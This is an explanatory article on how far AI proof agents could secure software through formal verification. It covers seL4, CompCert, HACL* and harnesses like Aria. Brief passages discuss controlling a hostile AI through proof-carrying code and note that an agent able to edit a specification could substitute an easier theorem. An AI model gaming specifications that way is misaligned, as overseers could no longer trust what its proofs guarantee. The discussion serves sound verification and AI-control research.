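# How much of the world's software could AI-assisted formal verification secure?

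## What does it mean to prove that software is secure?

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must or must not do. Testing is weaker because it checks the program's output on only some inputs. Computer scientists had the basic methods of program proof by the early 1970s, but verification stayed mostly a research pursuit because people had to write the proofs by hand, which took far more work than writing the programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write the proofs that a large system needs.

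In 2026, AI agents began to write such proofs in bulk. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents at Google DeepMind had verified the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Several companies now want to do the same for software in general. How much security that would provide depends first on what a finished proof guarantees, which is narrower than the word "proof" suggests.

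### The parts of a verified program

Bryan Parno, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the parts of software verification in Communications of the ACM. The specification describes what someone wants and what they assume about the environment. The program is ordinary code. The proof shows that the program computes what the specification requires. A separate program, the checker, reads all three and accepts or rejects them.

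The article's example is a routine that sorts a list A into a new list B. A specification that only requires each number in B to be smaller than the next is incomplete, because B must also hold the same numbers as A. A routine that ignored A and wrote 1, 2, 3 and so on into B could be validly proved to meet that specification.

People who write proofs usually work in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, where a small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) makes the final check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for Metamath, another proof system, that is only 300 lines of Python. Checking a proof is quick because the program only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules. Finding a proof is slow because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. The case for letting AI write proofs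 rests on this difference in speed.

The trusted computing base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be right for its conclusion to hold. It includes the proof checker's kernel, the specification, the mathematical model of the programming language or processor, and the physical machine. It also includes the compiler if the proof is about source code, but not if it is about machine instructions, as DeepMind's is. In the Signal work, some 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. A sceptic can rely on the kernel to check the proof and should spend their time reviewing those 26,000 lines.

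### A worked example: copying bytes into a buffer

Take a function that copies n bytes from one region of memory, src, into another, dst, which has room for cap bytes.

```
copy(dst, cap, src, n):
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        dst[i] = src[i]
        i = i + 1
```

The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what the caller must guarantee: 0 ≤ n ≤ cap, the program may write all cap bytes of dst and read at least n bytes of src, and the two regions do not overlap. The postcondition is what the function guarantees if the precondition holds: when it finishes, dst[k] = src[k] for every k from 0 to n − 1, and no other byte in memory has changed, apart from the function's own counter i.

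The loop may run any number of times, so a proof can't follow it pass by pass. Proofs about loops normally use a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n, that dst[k] = src[k] for every k below i, and that the loop has changed nothing in memory except the first i bytes of dst and the counter. The proof then takes four steps.

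1. Before the first pass, i = 0. There is no k from 0 up to i − 1, so nothing needs to match yet, and the precondition gives 0 ≤ n.
2. Suppose the invariant holds and another pass begins, so that i < n. The read of src[i] is legal because src has at least n bytes. The write to dst[i] is legal because i < n ≤ cap. After the write, dst[i] = src[i], and because the regions do not overlap, the write has not disturbed src. The match now extends to every k below i + 1, and i + 1 ≤ n, so the invariant still holds once i has gone up by one.
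3. The loop ends when i is no longer below n. The invariant has i ≤ n, so i = n. Put n for i in the invariant and the result is the postcondition.
4. The quantity n − i starts at n, falls by one with each pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop does end.

This short proof covers every length, capacity and content. A 64-byte copy alone has 2^512 possible contents, and no test suite could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Whether the copy overflows, however, depends on the length and capacity, not the contents. Suppose the programmer had written "while i <= n". Each call would copy one byte too many, but tests with lengths below cap would probably miss the error because the extra byte would land inside the buffer. The proof would fail at step 2, where i could now equal n and n could equal cap, because dst[cap] lies outside the buffer.

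The precondition also gives the caller work to do, and this matters more for security than the loop does. Every call to copy needs a proof that n ≤ cap. If n arrives in a network packet, no such proof exists, because the sender can put any number there. The programmer has to add a test that rejects the packet when n exceeds cap, which makes the proof possible. Without that test, the program has a buffer overflow. Metz used this kind of bug to explain the subject in *The New York Times* in November 2026: the program writes too much into memory, the excess overwrites other data, and an attacker uses this to get in.

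### From memory safety to confidentiality

The copy function's postcondition is a demanding one. Engineers often prove less, and sometimes they need to prove more.

Proving memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not, requires only the two legality arguments in step 2. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) defines the property exactly. It gives each memory address *a* two conditions, rd(*a*) and wr(*a*), which are true when it is safe to read or write there. It then describes an imaginary processor that stops at any instruction whose condition is false. A program is memory-safe if it never makes that processor stop in this way. A program proved memory-safe will behave the same way on a real processor, which makes no such checks.

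Freedom from crashes requires more than memory safety. The program must also never divide by zero, leave an error unhandled, or loop endlessly while somebody is waiting for an answer. A program that stops with an error message on every input is useless, even though it is memory-safe.

Functional correctness means that a program's results always match its specification. A version of copy that returns without copying anything never crashes or accesses a byte it shouldn't, but it fails the postcondition. Copying between overlapping regions can also give a wrong result even though every memory access is legal. If dst starts one byte after src, the loop reads back what it has just written and fills the buffer with repeats of the first byte.

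Security properties such as confidentiality do not follow from functional correctness. Suppose a server keeps a 64-byte buffer in which the first 16 bytes hold a reply and the rest hold data left over from earlier work, including a key. A caller copies all 64 bytes into an outgoing message. The copy stays within the buffer and is exact, but it sends out the key. To rule this out, a specification has to compare runs of the program and require that an outsider see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret. Encryption needs a subtler requirement because the encrypted text changes with the message, so cryptographers specify what an attacker with limited computing power can learn. The Signal proofs concern properties of this kind, including authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after an attacker briefly compromises a device.

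Proofs of higher-level properties nearly always depend on memory safety, because a stray write can change any variable in the program, including the ones the proof relies on.

### Having a proof and being secure

"This program has a proof" means little unless the reader knows what theorem was proved. For example, a sorting routine that always writes 1, 2, 3 can be proved to produce sorted output, even though it ignores its input.

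A much better claim is that a program is secure against a class of attack, and verification can support it. This requires a theorem whose property rules out every attack in the class, and a trusted computing base that behaves as the proof assumes. A memory-safe program has no buffer overflows for an attacker to use, including those nobody has thought of yet, and no amount of patching can give that assurance.

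A program is secure if no attacker can cause anything its owners want to prevent, by any route. No theorem about code proves this, since the routes include stolen passwords, faulty hardware and deceived staff. As Parno puts it in the ACM article, verification "simply narrows the possibility for errors and vulnerabilities to creep in."

Press reports can make a proof sound broader than it is. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) claims in its headline that DeepMind's system proved that the encryption of both Signal and WhatsApp works. The proofs concern libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, compiled for one kind of Linux machine. Libnanews notes that they represent the low-level cryptographic components by contracts and assumptions. This is a strong result about a class of attacks on one body of code, but it does not certify every Signal app on every phone.

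### The halting-problem objection

Anyone who has taken a computer science course may object that this is impossible. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives an example close to security: no procedure can decide from source code, for every program, whether the program leaves a certain part of memory untouched.

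No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will overflow a buffer. Given any program M and input w, we can build a new program that runs M on w inside a sealed simulation and then, if M ever finishes, writes one byte past the end of a buffer. The new program overflows its buffer exactly when M halts on w. A perfect overflow detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

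The theorem rules out a general method that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that the theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular program has the property. Verification does not require a general method, because a checker can accept only programs that come with a valid proof. Such a checker will reject some safe programs because nobody has found their proofs, but it will accept no unsafe ones. For security, rejecting a safe program is better than accepting an unsafe one.

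Programmers can also choose to write programs whose proofs exist. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the field, warned in a 1971 paper quoted in *Correct by construction* (2018) that a programmer who leaves the proof until the program is finished can expect severe trouble, and said that developing the two together would take less effort. If a proof fails, the programmer can change the code, as with the added test on n. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to AI alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and propose building models from operations already proved to be aligned.

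Tegmark and Omohundro go further and turn the objection around. They argue that real computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is right in principle but helps little in practice. One kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, and a proof that checks each of them is useless. Verification is practical only if a short proof exists and someone can find it with reasonable effort. Dijkstra's answer helps least with old code, which was written without a proof in mind.

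### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way to safely run code from an untrusted source, based on the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy. The producer writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and ships the code and proof together. The consumer checks the proof once and can then run the code any number of times, at full speed, with no further checks.

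Necula and Lee give a small example of a policy. An operating system keeps a table in which each user's entry has two words, a tag and a data word. The system lets users install their own code inside it to work on their entries. The policy, which takes a line or two of logic to state, allows a user's code to read both words of that user's entry and to write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The code may not touch any other part of the table or the system.

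The producer and the consumer both run the same procedure, which works backwards through the machine code from the last instruction and builds one logical formula. For an instruction that stores a value, for example, the procedure adds the condition that the address must be writable. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer cannot choose what to prove, because the consumer recomputes the formula from the code it receives and rejects a proof of something easier or a proof for another program. If an attacker tampers with the package, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy and so does no harm as the policy defines it.

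The scheme worked on small programs. Necula and Lee wrote network packet filters, which select the packets an application needs, in hand-tuned assembly language. Checking a filter's proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the standard interpreted language of the time. But Necula and Lee called automating the production of proofs one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Necula doubted that his method of proving finished code would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would instead generate proofs as they compiled the code.

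Proof agents are AI systems that write a proof, read the checker's errors and try again. They now take on the step that held Necula back, and they fit the role of untrusted producer well. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the agent has to retry. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this argument to a hostile AI, which may write the code and the proof but not the proof-checker. The specification must be protected too, since an agent that can edit it could substitute a theorem that is easier to prove. Even then, the proof covers only the stated property, so a packet filter proven to be memory-safe may still drop every packet.

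### Who proposes to verify the world's software

Forecasts of nearly bug-free software have a poor record. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra thought it a real possibility that, well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would build demanding systems virtually free of bugs, with a few per cent of the labour such systems then took. Current proposals instead rely on cheap machine search for proofs, and their promised results differ.

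Kleppmann makes an economic argument. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them; verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took half a person-day for each line of code. He argues that AI makes proofs cheaper and also increases demand for them, because it produces more code than people want to review. He expects that programmers will eventually write a specification and never look at the code that implements it, much as they ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. He predicts that verification will "go mainstream" and that the hard part will then be defining the right specification.

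The start-ups are aiming at larger markets. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth, founded in early 2026, wants to check code across programming languages and generate proofs that outsiders can inspect. Metz groups it with the start-ups Axiom and Logical Intelligence and the laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which hope to use Lean to verify the world's software in hours or days, where experts need years. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom wants to build a verified foundation on which AI agents can write software. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic has extended its mathematical model Aristotle to C programs and chip designs. These are aims, and the companies are raising money on them. Metz cautions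 that someone must first write the specifications, and that designers cannot foresee everything that happens once people use an application.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* starts from the threat of AI-assisted attacks. Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and attackers can use the same capability. They need only one bug, while defenders have to find them all. Galois therefore wants proofs for critical components, such as memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries, to remove "entire classes of vulnerabilities" before release. That goal is defensible, but the company's promise of "the last patch you need" is defensible only if attackers can't reach any unproved components.

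Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, focuses on critical cyber-physical systems, meaning software that controls equipment such as power plants, cars and pacemakers. Its paper *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that AI could bring verification into wide use there "in years not decades". It gives more weight than the other proposals to tools that draft specifications from ordinary language, help people compare them and point out edge cases. When an underlying component changes, a tool could generate a new program from the old specification.

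Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, make the most demanding proposal. They want powerful AI itself to run only as proof-carrying code, on hardware that cannot run anything else, and they call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. The deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. They list cybersecurity among the easier first targets and say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is easy to state in English, but a formal version has to define access for every login, network service and piece of firmware on the machine. It would also still allow a thief to log in with a stolen password.

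## What did seL4, CompCert and HACL* show, and what did they cost?

Proposals to verify the world's software build on a few systems that people verified by hand. The best documented are seL4, an operating-system kernel; CompCert, a C compiler; and HACL*, a cryptographic library. Their developers published what they proved, what they still had to trust and how much work it took, so these systems provide a baseline for judging claims that AI has reduced the work of proving software correct.

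### seL4: from an abstract specification to machine code

An operating-system kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can compromise the whole system. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only basic jobs such as passing messages, mapping memory and checking capabilities, the tokens a program must hold before it can use anything. It leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and leaves out the assembly and the code that starts the machine.

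The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, describes what each system call does but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification, at 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generated it from a prototype that the team had written in the programming language Haskell. The third description is the C code itself. Two refinement proofs link the three, each showing that the more detailed version does only what the more abstract one allows. Together they show that the C code never departs from the abstract specification, so no system call can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers, whatever arguments an attacker passes.

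Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. Some of these ensure that the kernel can safely delete an object and reuse its memory. A leftover reference to the object would let a program reach whatever the kernel puts there next, and searching all of memory for such references would be slow. The invariants guarantee that every object in use has a capability pointing to it, and that this capability sits below the capability for the surrounding memory in a family tree. They also guarantee that references can be traced in both directions. If the capability for a region has no children in the tree, which the kernel can check by comparing one pointer, then nothing in the region is in use and nothing elsewhere points into it.

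The 2009 proof covered seL4's C source but not the compiled code, so a compiler bug could still have broken the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that closed this gap by using automatic logic solvers to prove that the compiled machine code matches the meaning of the C code. The compiler and linker therefore no longer have to be trusted, but the hand-written assembly, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware still do.

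The team also proved two security properties. One is integrity, which means that a program cannot change anything it has no authority to write. Refinement preserves integrity, so the team only had to prove it for the abstract specification. This took about a tenth of the work they estimated for a direct proof about the C code.

Confidentiality was harder to prove because refinement does not preserve it. If a specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1, code that returns the value of a secret bit meets the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and then repair the earlier proofs. They also changed the scheduler, because its decisions could carry information between programs. The theorem holds only for systems configured to close certain other channels, and it does not cover leaks through the processor's caches.

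### What the seL4 proofs cost

Klein and colleagues broke the effort down in person-years (a person-year is the work one person does in a year). Some of their figures come from weekly records, and others are rough estimates.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
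| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof of an optimised path for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proof from C to machine code | 2 |
| Specification and proof for configuring systems on seL4 | 2 |

The 20 person-years usually quoted for seL4 cover only the correctness proof, and nearly half of that effort went into tools. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, five times the effort of writing the kernel. Kleppmann's figure of half a person-day per line includes the tools; without them, it is closer to a quarter. All the work in the table totals about 31 person-years.

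The team estimated that a similar new kernel would need 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including the kernel itself. That comes to $127 a line, against $362 for the original. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a high level of conventional security certification, which gives weaker assurance. (The 2009 paper's figure of $10,000 is a misprint, which the team later corrected.) Nobody had tested the estimate of 6 person-years by building a second kernel, so it is weaker evidence than the 11 person-years they spent.

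Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one piece of code checked for zero. Some of these defects could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

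Verification also restricted the design. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core and keeps interrupts mostly switched off, because proofs about interleaved execution are much harder. As a result, the kernel could only be guaranteed to respond to an interrupt within 481 microseconds, while the team thought a limit about a tenth as long was achievable. Sending a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 188 in the best unverified one. That slowdown is small compared with the one in the 1970s, when an attempt to verify a Unix kernel made it ten times slower.

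### CompCert: a compiler that preserves meaning

A proof about source code is of little use if the compiler introduces a bug. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into assembly code and comes with a proof in Rocq, then called Coq. AI agents have since ported CompCert to Lean.

The theorem is called semantic preservation. A program's behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined, such as reading outside an array. If the source program can't go wrong and the compiler produces a compiled program from it, every behaviour of the compiled program is also a behaviour of the source program.

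The condition on S matters for security because the theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled program if the source has a buffer overflow. The theorem also allows the compiler to stop with an error message. It only rules out the compiler silently producing wrong code from a sound program.

CompCert works in 14 passes, and the theorem for the whole compiler follows from one theorem for each pass. Register allocation is a good example. A program may use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, so variables have to share them. Take a function with input x, which the compiler keeps in register R1:

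```
Original          After allocation
a = x + 1         R2 = R1 + 1
b = a * 2         R2 = R2 * 2
c = b + x         R1 = R2 + R1
return c          return R1
```

Here a and b share R2, and x and c share R1. To prove that both versions return the same result, we need a relation between their states that holds after every step. This relation can't require every variable to equal its register, because registers are reused. If x is 5, then a is 6, but R2 holds 12 after the second line.

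The relation that works covers only live variables, whose current values the program may still use. Before the second line, a and x are live, with a in R2 and x in R1. Both versions then double the value of a, so b equals R2. The value of x is still in R1, because the compiler never gives the same register to two variables that are live at the same time. The program won't read a again, so its old value doesn't matter. The same argument works for every kind of instruction. At the end c is live and equals R1, so both versions return 17. This is called a simulation proof because each step of the original program has a matching step in the compiled one.

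Choosing which variables share a register is a hard problem, and the code that solves it would be difficult to prove correct. In CompCert, Leroy left that code unverified and instead proved the correctness of a small checker, which rejects any allocation that puts two conflicting variables in the same place. Proof agents are now useful for the same reason, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they write and the agents themselves don't need to be verified.

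CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq to develop. About 14% of those lines are the compiler, 10% define the languages and 76% are the proof. That is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. On a small set of test programs, its compiled code ran 12% slower than code from GCC, a standard free compiler, at GCC's second optimisation level. The company AbsInt now sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen has used it for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power plants.

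### Six processor-years of random tests

CompCert's proof did not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker, or whether the formal definition of C matched the real language. To address the last gap, the team wrote the definition in several styles, proved them equivalent and tested it, according to ETAPS, the European conference series on software theory and practice.

Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, then tested the compiler independently. It generates random C programs that have only one correct output, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler's version prints a different result, that compiler is probably at fault. In three years of testing up to 2011, Csmith's developers found bugs in all 11 compilers they tested and reported more than 325, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler.

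Six bugs found in CompCert silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end. One made the compiler treat −1 ≤ 1 as false in certain expressions. Two other bugs arose even though the proof was valid, because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field. CompCert generated numbers too large for the field, and the assembler rejected them.

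Csmith's developers found errors in the optimisation passes of every compiler they tested except CompCert. CompCert's main developer responded to bugs in the unverified part of the front end by extending the proof to more of it. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is the best experimental evidence that verification works, because the same test covered verified and unverified code and found bugs only in the unverified code and the hardware model. However, Csmith does not generate every feature of C, so it could have missed errors involving rarer features.

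### HACL*: cryptography with secret-independent timing

Cryptographic code is short, but its bugs are serious. In *HACL∗*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues count 11 vulnerabilities published between the start of 2016 and their paper in 2017 in the core algorithms of OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library. Six concerned memory safety, three leaked secrets through timing, and two were errors in arithmetic on large numbers. HACL* has proofs against all three kinds of bug.

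A correctness proof has to show that fast code gives the results its specification defines, even when the two look very different. One example is the arithmetic in Poly1305, an algorithm that detects tampering with messages. Poly1305 works with numbers below 2^130 − 5, and its specification defines addition in one line, as the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 2^130 − 5. Such a number doesn't fit in one 64-bit word, so fast code splits it across three words, with 42 or 44 bits in each. The code adds two numbers by adding their corresponding words without carrying, because the spare bits in each word have room for the excess.

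The theorem is that the three resulting words, read as one number, represent the sum in the specification. Its precondition is that none of the three additions exceeds 64 bits. Every caller has to prove that precondition, as with the length in the copy function.

The timing proof covers a different danger, which is that a program's running time can reveal its secrets. For example, if a program checks a password guess one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, an attacker can time it to work out the password byte by byte. HACL* stores secrets in a special integer type. Programmers can add or combine these integers, but they cannot use them to choose a branch or a memory address, and they cannot divide them, because division takes a varying time on most processors. The resulting theorem is that an attacker who sees every branch and every memory address cannot distinguish two runs that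 differ only in their secrets. It does not cover attacks that measure power consumption, or processors on which multiplication takes a varying time.

The developers wrote the library in F*, a language in which a function's type can include its precondition and postcondition. The F* type checker turns these into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. A tool called KreMLin then deletes the proofs and translates the remaining code into readable C. The team proved on paper that the translation method preserves all three properties. But they still have to trust the type checker, Z3, KreMLin and the C compiler, which is much more than the small kernel that users of a proof assistant have to trust.

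Compiling HACL* with CompCert would remove the C compiler from the list, but the code would run more slowly. The key-exchange algorithm Curve25519 took about six times as many cycles with CompCert as with GCC, mainly because CompCert lacked 128-bit integers. The team expected most users to choose GCC. With GCC, most of the library was as fast as other C code, though hand-written assembly was often two or three times faster.

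HACL* took much less work than seL4. It had 801 lines of specification and 22,926 lines of F* code and proof, which produced 7,225 lines of C. Simple algorithms such as the cipher ChaCha20 took about a person-week each, while those needing large-number arithmetic together took several person-months.

The library has also reached far more users. Firefox includes parts of it, the Linux kernel uses its Curve25519 code, and Python has, since version 3.12, used its hash functions when OpenSSL does not supply them. The HACL* repository now lists more algorithms, including AES-GCM and SHA-3. Researchers have since found flaws around code derived from HACL*, so the proofs do not cover everything that ships with it.

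### A red team on board a helicopter

Random tests resemble accidents more than attacks. The best-known test against human attackers came from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A separate red team of professional hackers tried to take control of the vehicles, and succeeded at the start of the programme, when the vehicles still ran their original software.

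On the Little Bird helicopter's mission computer, the engineers used seL4 to separate the critical software from a Linux virtual machine that handled the camera. In 2015 the red team had six weeks and started with full control of the Linux virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had already worked. They could not break out of it or interfere with the rest of the aircraft. A later attack, carried out while the helicopter was flying, also failed.

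The exercise directly tested the kind of isolation that seL4's integrity proof covers, and it shows that a verified kernel can limit the damage from unverified software running on it. Nobody verified the Linux system or the camera software, and an attacker who controlled them could still have falsified the pictures. The engineers also redesigned the system at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. One team's failed attack over six weeks is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the integrity proof.

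### Why cost grew faster than size

A kernel ten times as large as seL4 would probably take more than ten times as long to verify, because each operation has to preserve every invariant, including those about data it isn't meant to change. A kernel with twice as many operations is likely to need about twice as many invariants, which makes about four times as many combinations to prove.

Small local optimisations to seL4 took little effort to reprove, and a new system call that combined existing ones took less than a quarter of a person-month. Adding interrupts and the full memory system brought many new invariants that the whole kernel had to preserve, and the new proofs took 1.5 to 2 person-years. Another change introduced capabilities that the kernel creates during a message and deletes after one use. It affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing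 the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

Researchers in the seL4 group later measured how statement size, proof length and effort were related across thousands of lemmas, the intermediate theorems from which a large proof is built. In 2014 they found that effort rose roughly in proportion to proof length. In 2015 they found that proof length rose roughly with the square of the statement's size, counting all the definitions it depends on. Together, these results suggest that a statement twice as large takes about four times as much work to prove. But they concern individual lemmas in Isabelle, so they don't give a formula for the effort of verifying a whole program in any language.

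In their review of earlier work, Klein and colleagues report that a larger German project, Verisoft XT, set out to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V correct. Hyper-V is a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, and had about 100,000 lines of C. The project gave up on that proof and demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised hypervisor instead.

CompCert and HACL* suggest that the steep growth comes more from dependencies between parts of the code than from size alone. Each CompCert pass needed between 1,500 and 3,000 lines for its specification and proof, and a new pass leaves the old proofs intact as long as its input and output languages stay the same. A new HACL* algorithm doesn't affect the existing ones either, and it can reuse their arithmetic. Code that divides into independent parts should therefore take roughly as much work to verify as the parts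 would separately. A kernel is harder to divide because its operations share so much data.

### What the three have in common

All three systems are small. seL4, HACL* and the verified part of CompCert total about 22,000 lines. They also have narrow interfaces. seL4 has a few system calls, CompCert takes in one program and outputs another, and HACL*'s functions read and write known buffers.

In all three projects, it was unusually easy to agree on the specification. HACL* took its specifications from published standards. The 25-page standard for SHA-256, a widely used hash function, became about 70 lines of F*, which could be run against the official test cases. Few people would dispute CompCert's goal, that a compiled program should keep its meaning, although writing down the meaning of C took years. The seL4 team had to invent most of their specification, but they were also designing the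 kernel and could change either one to fit the other.

Cryptographic algorithms rarely change once standards bodies publish them. seL4 kept changing, and its proofs and specifications grew to 480,000 lines by 2014. But its developers discussed changes to the main version with the verification team before making them, which few software companies do.

All three teams wrote new code to verify instead of proving a finished program correct as it stood. The seL4 team designed a new kernel with the proof in mind, Leroy wrote CompCert in the language of the proof assistant, and the HACL* team rewrote known algorithms in F*. Zinzindohoué and colleagues compare their SHA-256 with an earlier proof by Andrew Appel, who verified a C implementation adapted from OpenSSL. Appel's proof took about 9,000 lines of Coq, while HACL*'s specification, code and proof took 708 lines of F*. Part of this difference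 comes from better automation, and part from the HACL* team's freedom to choose the code it verified.

### Verification in industry before AI

Companies began using these methods well before AI could write the proofs, usually for small pieces of code that protected much larger systems. For example, Amazon's engineers wrote the routines in s2n-bignum, a library of large-number arithmetic for cryptography, in assembly language and proved the resulting machine code correct in the proof assistant HOL Light. This means that users don't have to trust a compiler, and the verification doesn't slow the code down.

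Amazon used a method that took less work for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the model, for example that a rule forbidding access always overrides one that permits it. They then checked that the production code, written in Rust, behaved the same way as the model on millions of random inputs. The proofs apply only to the model, so the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

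Verifying hypervisors became feasible once engineers stopped trying to prove all of the code correct. Researchers at Columbia University moved the security-critical parts of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into a core of a few thousand lines. They proved that this core protects each virtual machine's data even if an attacker controls the rest of KVM. In 2025 Amazon announced a similar design for its cloud, in which a small verified component isolates customers' virtual machines from one another.

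## How well can AI write the proofs?

In 2026, proof agents took over much of the proof writing that experts had done by hand. When people have already stated a theorem and its supporting lemmas, the best agents almost always prove them. They succeed less often on new code, where they must also find the intermediate steps.

### How a proof agent works

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes one of the simplest designs. The system, Aria, runs Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, inside a control program called a harness. Aria handles each lemma in five steps.

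1. Read the goal. The prompt contains only the lemma's name, so the agent opens the source file and reads the statement and the definitions it uses.
2. Search for lemmas. The agent looks for lemmas that it can apply, and often for a similar lemma whose proof it can imitate.
3. Write a proof. The agent writes a full list of tactics, which are commands that turn a goal into simpler goals until none remain.
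4. Run the checker. The harness runs the proof assistant Rocq on the file, one tactic at a time. If a tactic fails or takes more than 300 seconds, the harness stops and reports the line, the error and the goal that was still open.
5. Repair. The agent reads the report, revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times. It keeps a record of its earlier attempts so that it can avoid repeating them.

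Suppose the lemma is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A first attempt might be:

```
intros [HP HQ].   (* assume P and call it HP; assume Q and call it HQ *)
split.            (* prove Q first, then P *)
exact HP.         (* use HP to prove Q *)
```

The harness reports that the third line failed because HP proves P, while the open goal is Q. The agent changes HP to HQ, uses HP for the remaining goal, and Rocq accepts the proof.

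In longer proofs, an agent's record of failed attempts eventually crowds out the useful information. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EasyProver. To avoid this problem, it lets an agent pass a lemma to another agent that starts with an empty record. The second agent may need dozens of attempts, but it returns only the result. The hardest proofs used more than 300 of these helper agents.

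An agent may also fail because the lemma is false, in which case trying again won't help. In *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), each agent that fails reports what it tried and whether it suspects a counterexample. A coordinating agent reads these reports and decides whether to try again, correct the lemma or change the whole plan.

Attempting a proof can also uncover bugs that tests miss. In one task, two models wrote the standard version of push–relabel, an algorithm that finds the maximum flow through a network. The code passed all its tests, but during the proof an agent found a network on which the code violated its specification. The specification treated a connection listed twice differently from the textbook definition. With Claude Opus 5, the system then repaired the code and proved it correct, though a person might have changed the specification instead.

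### Why a wrong proof costs only time

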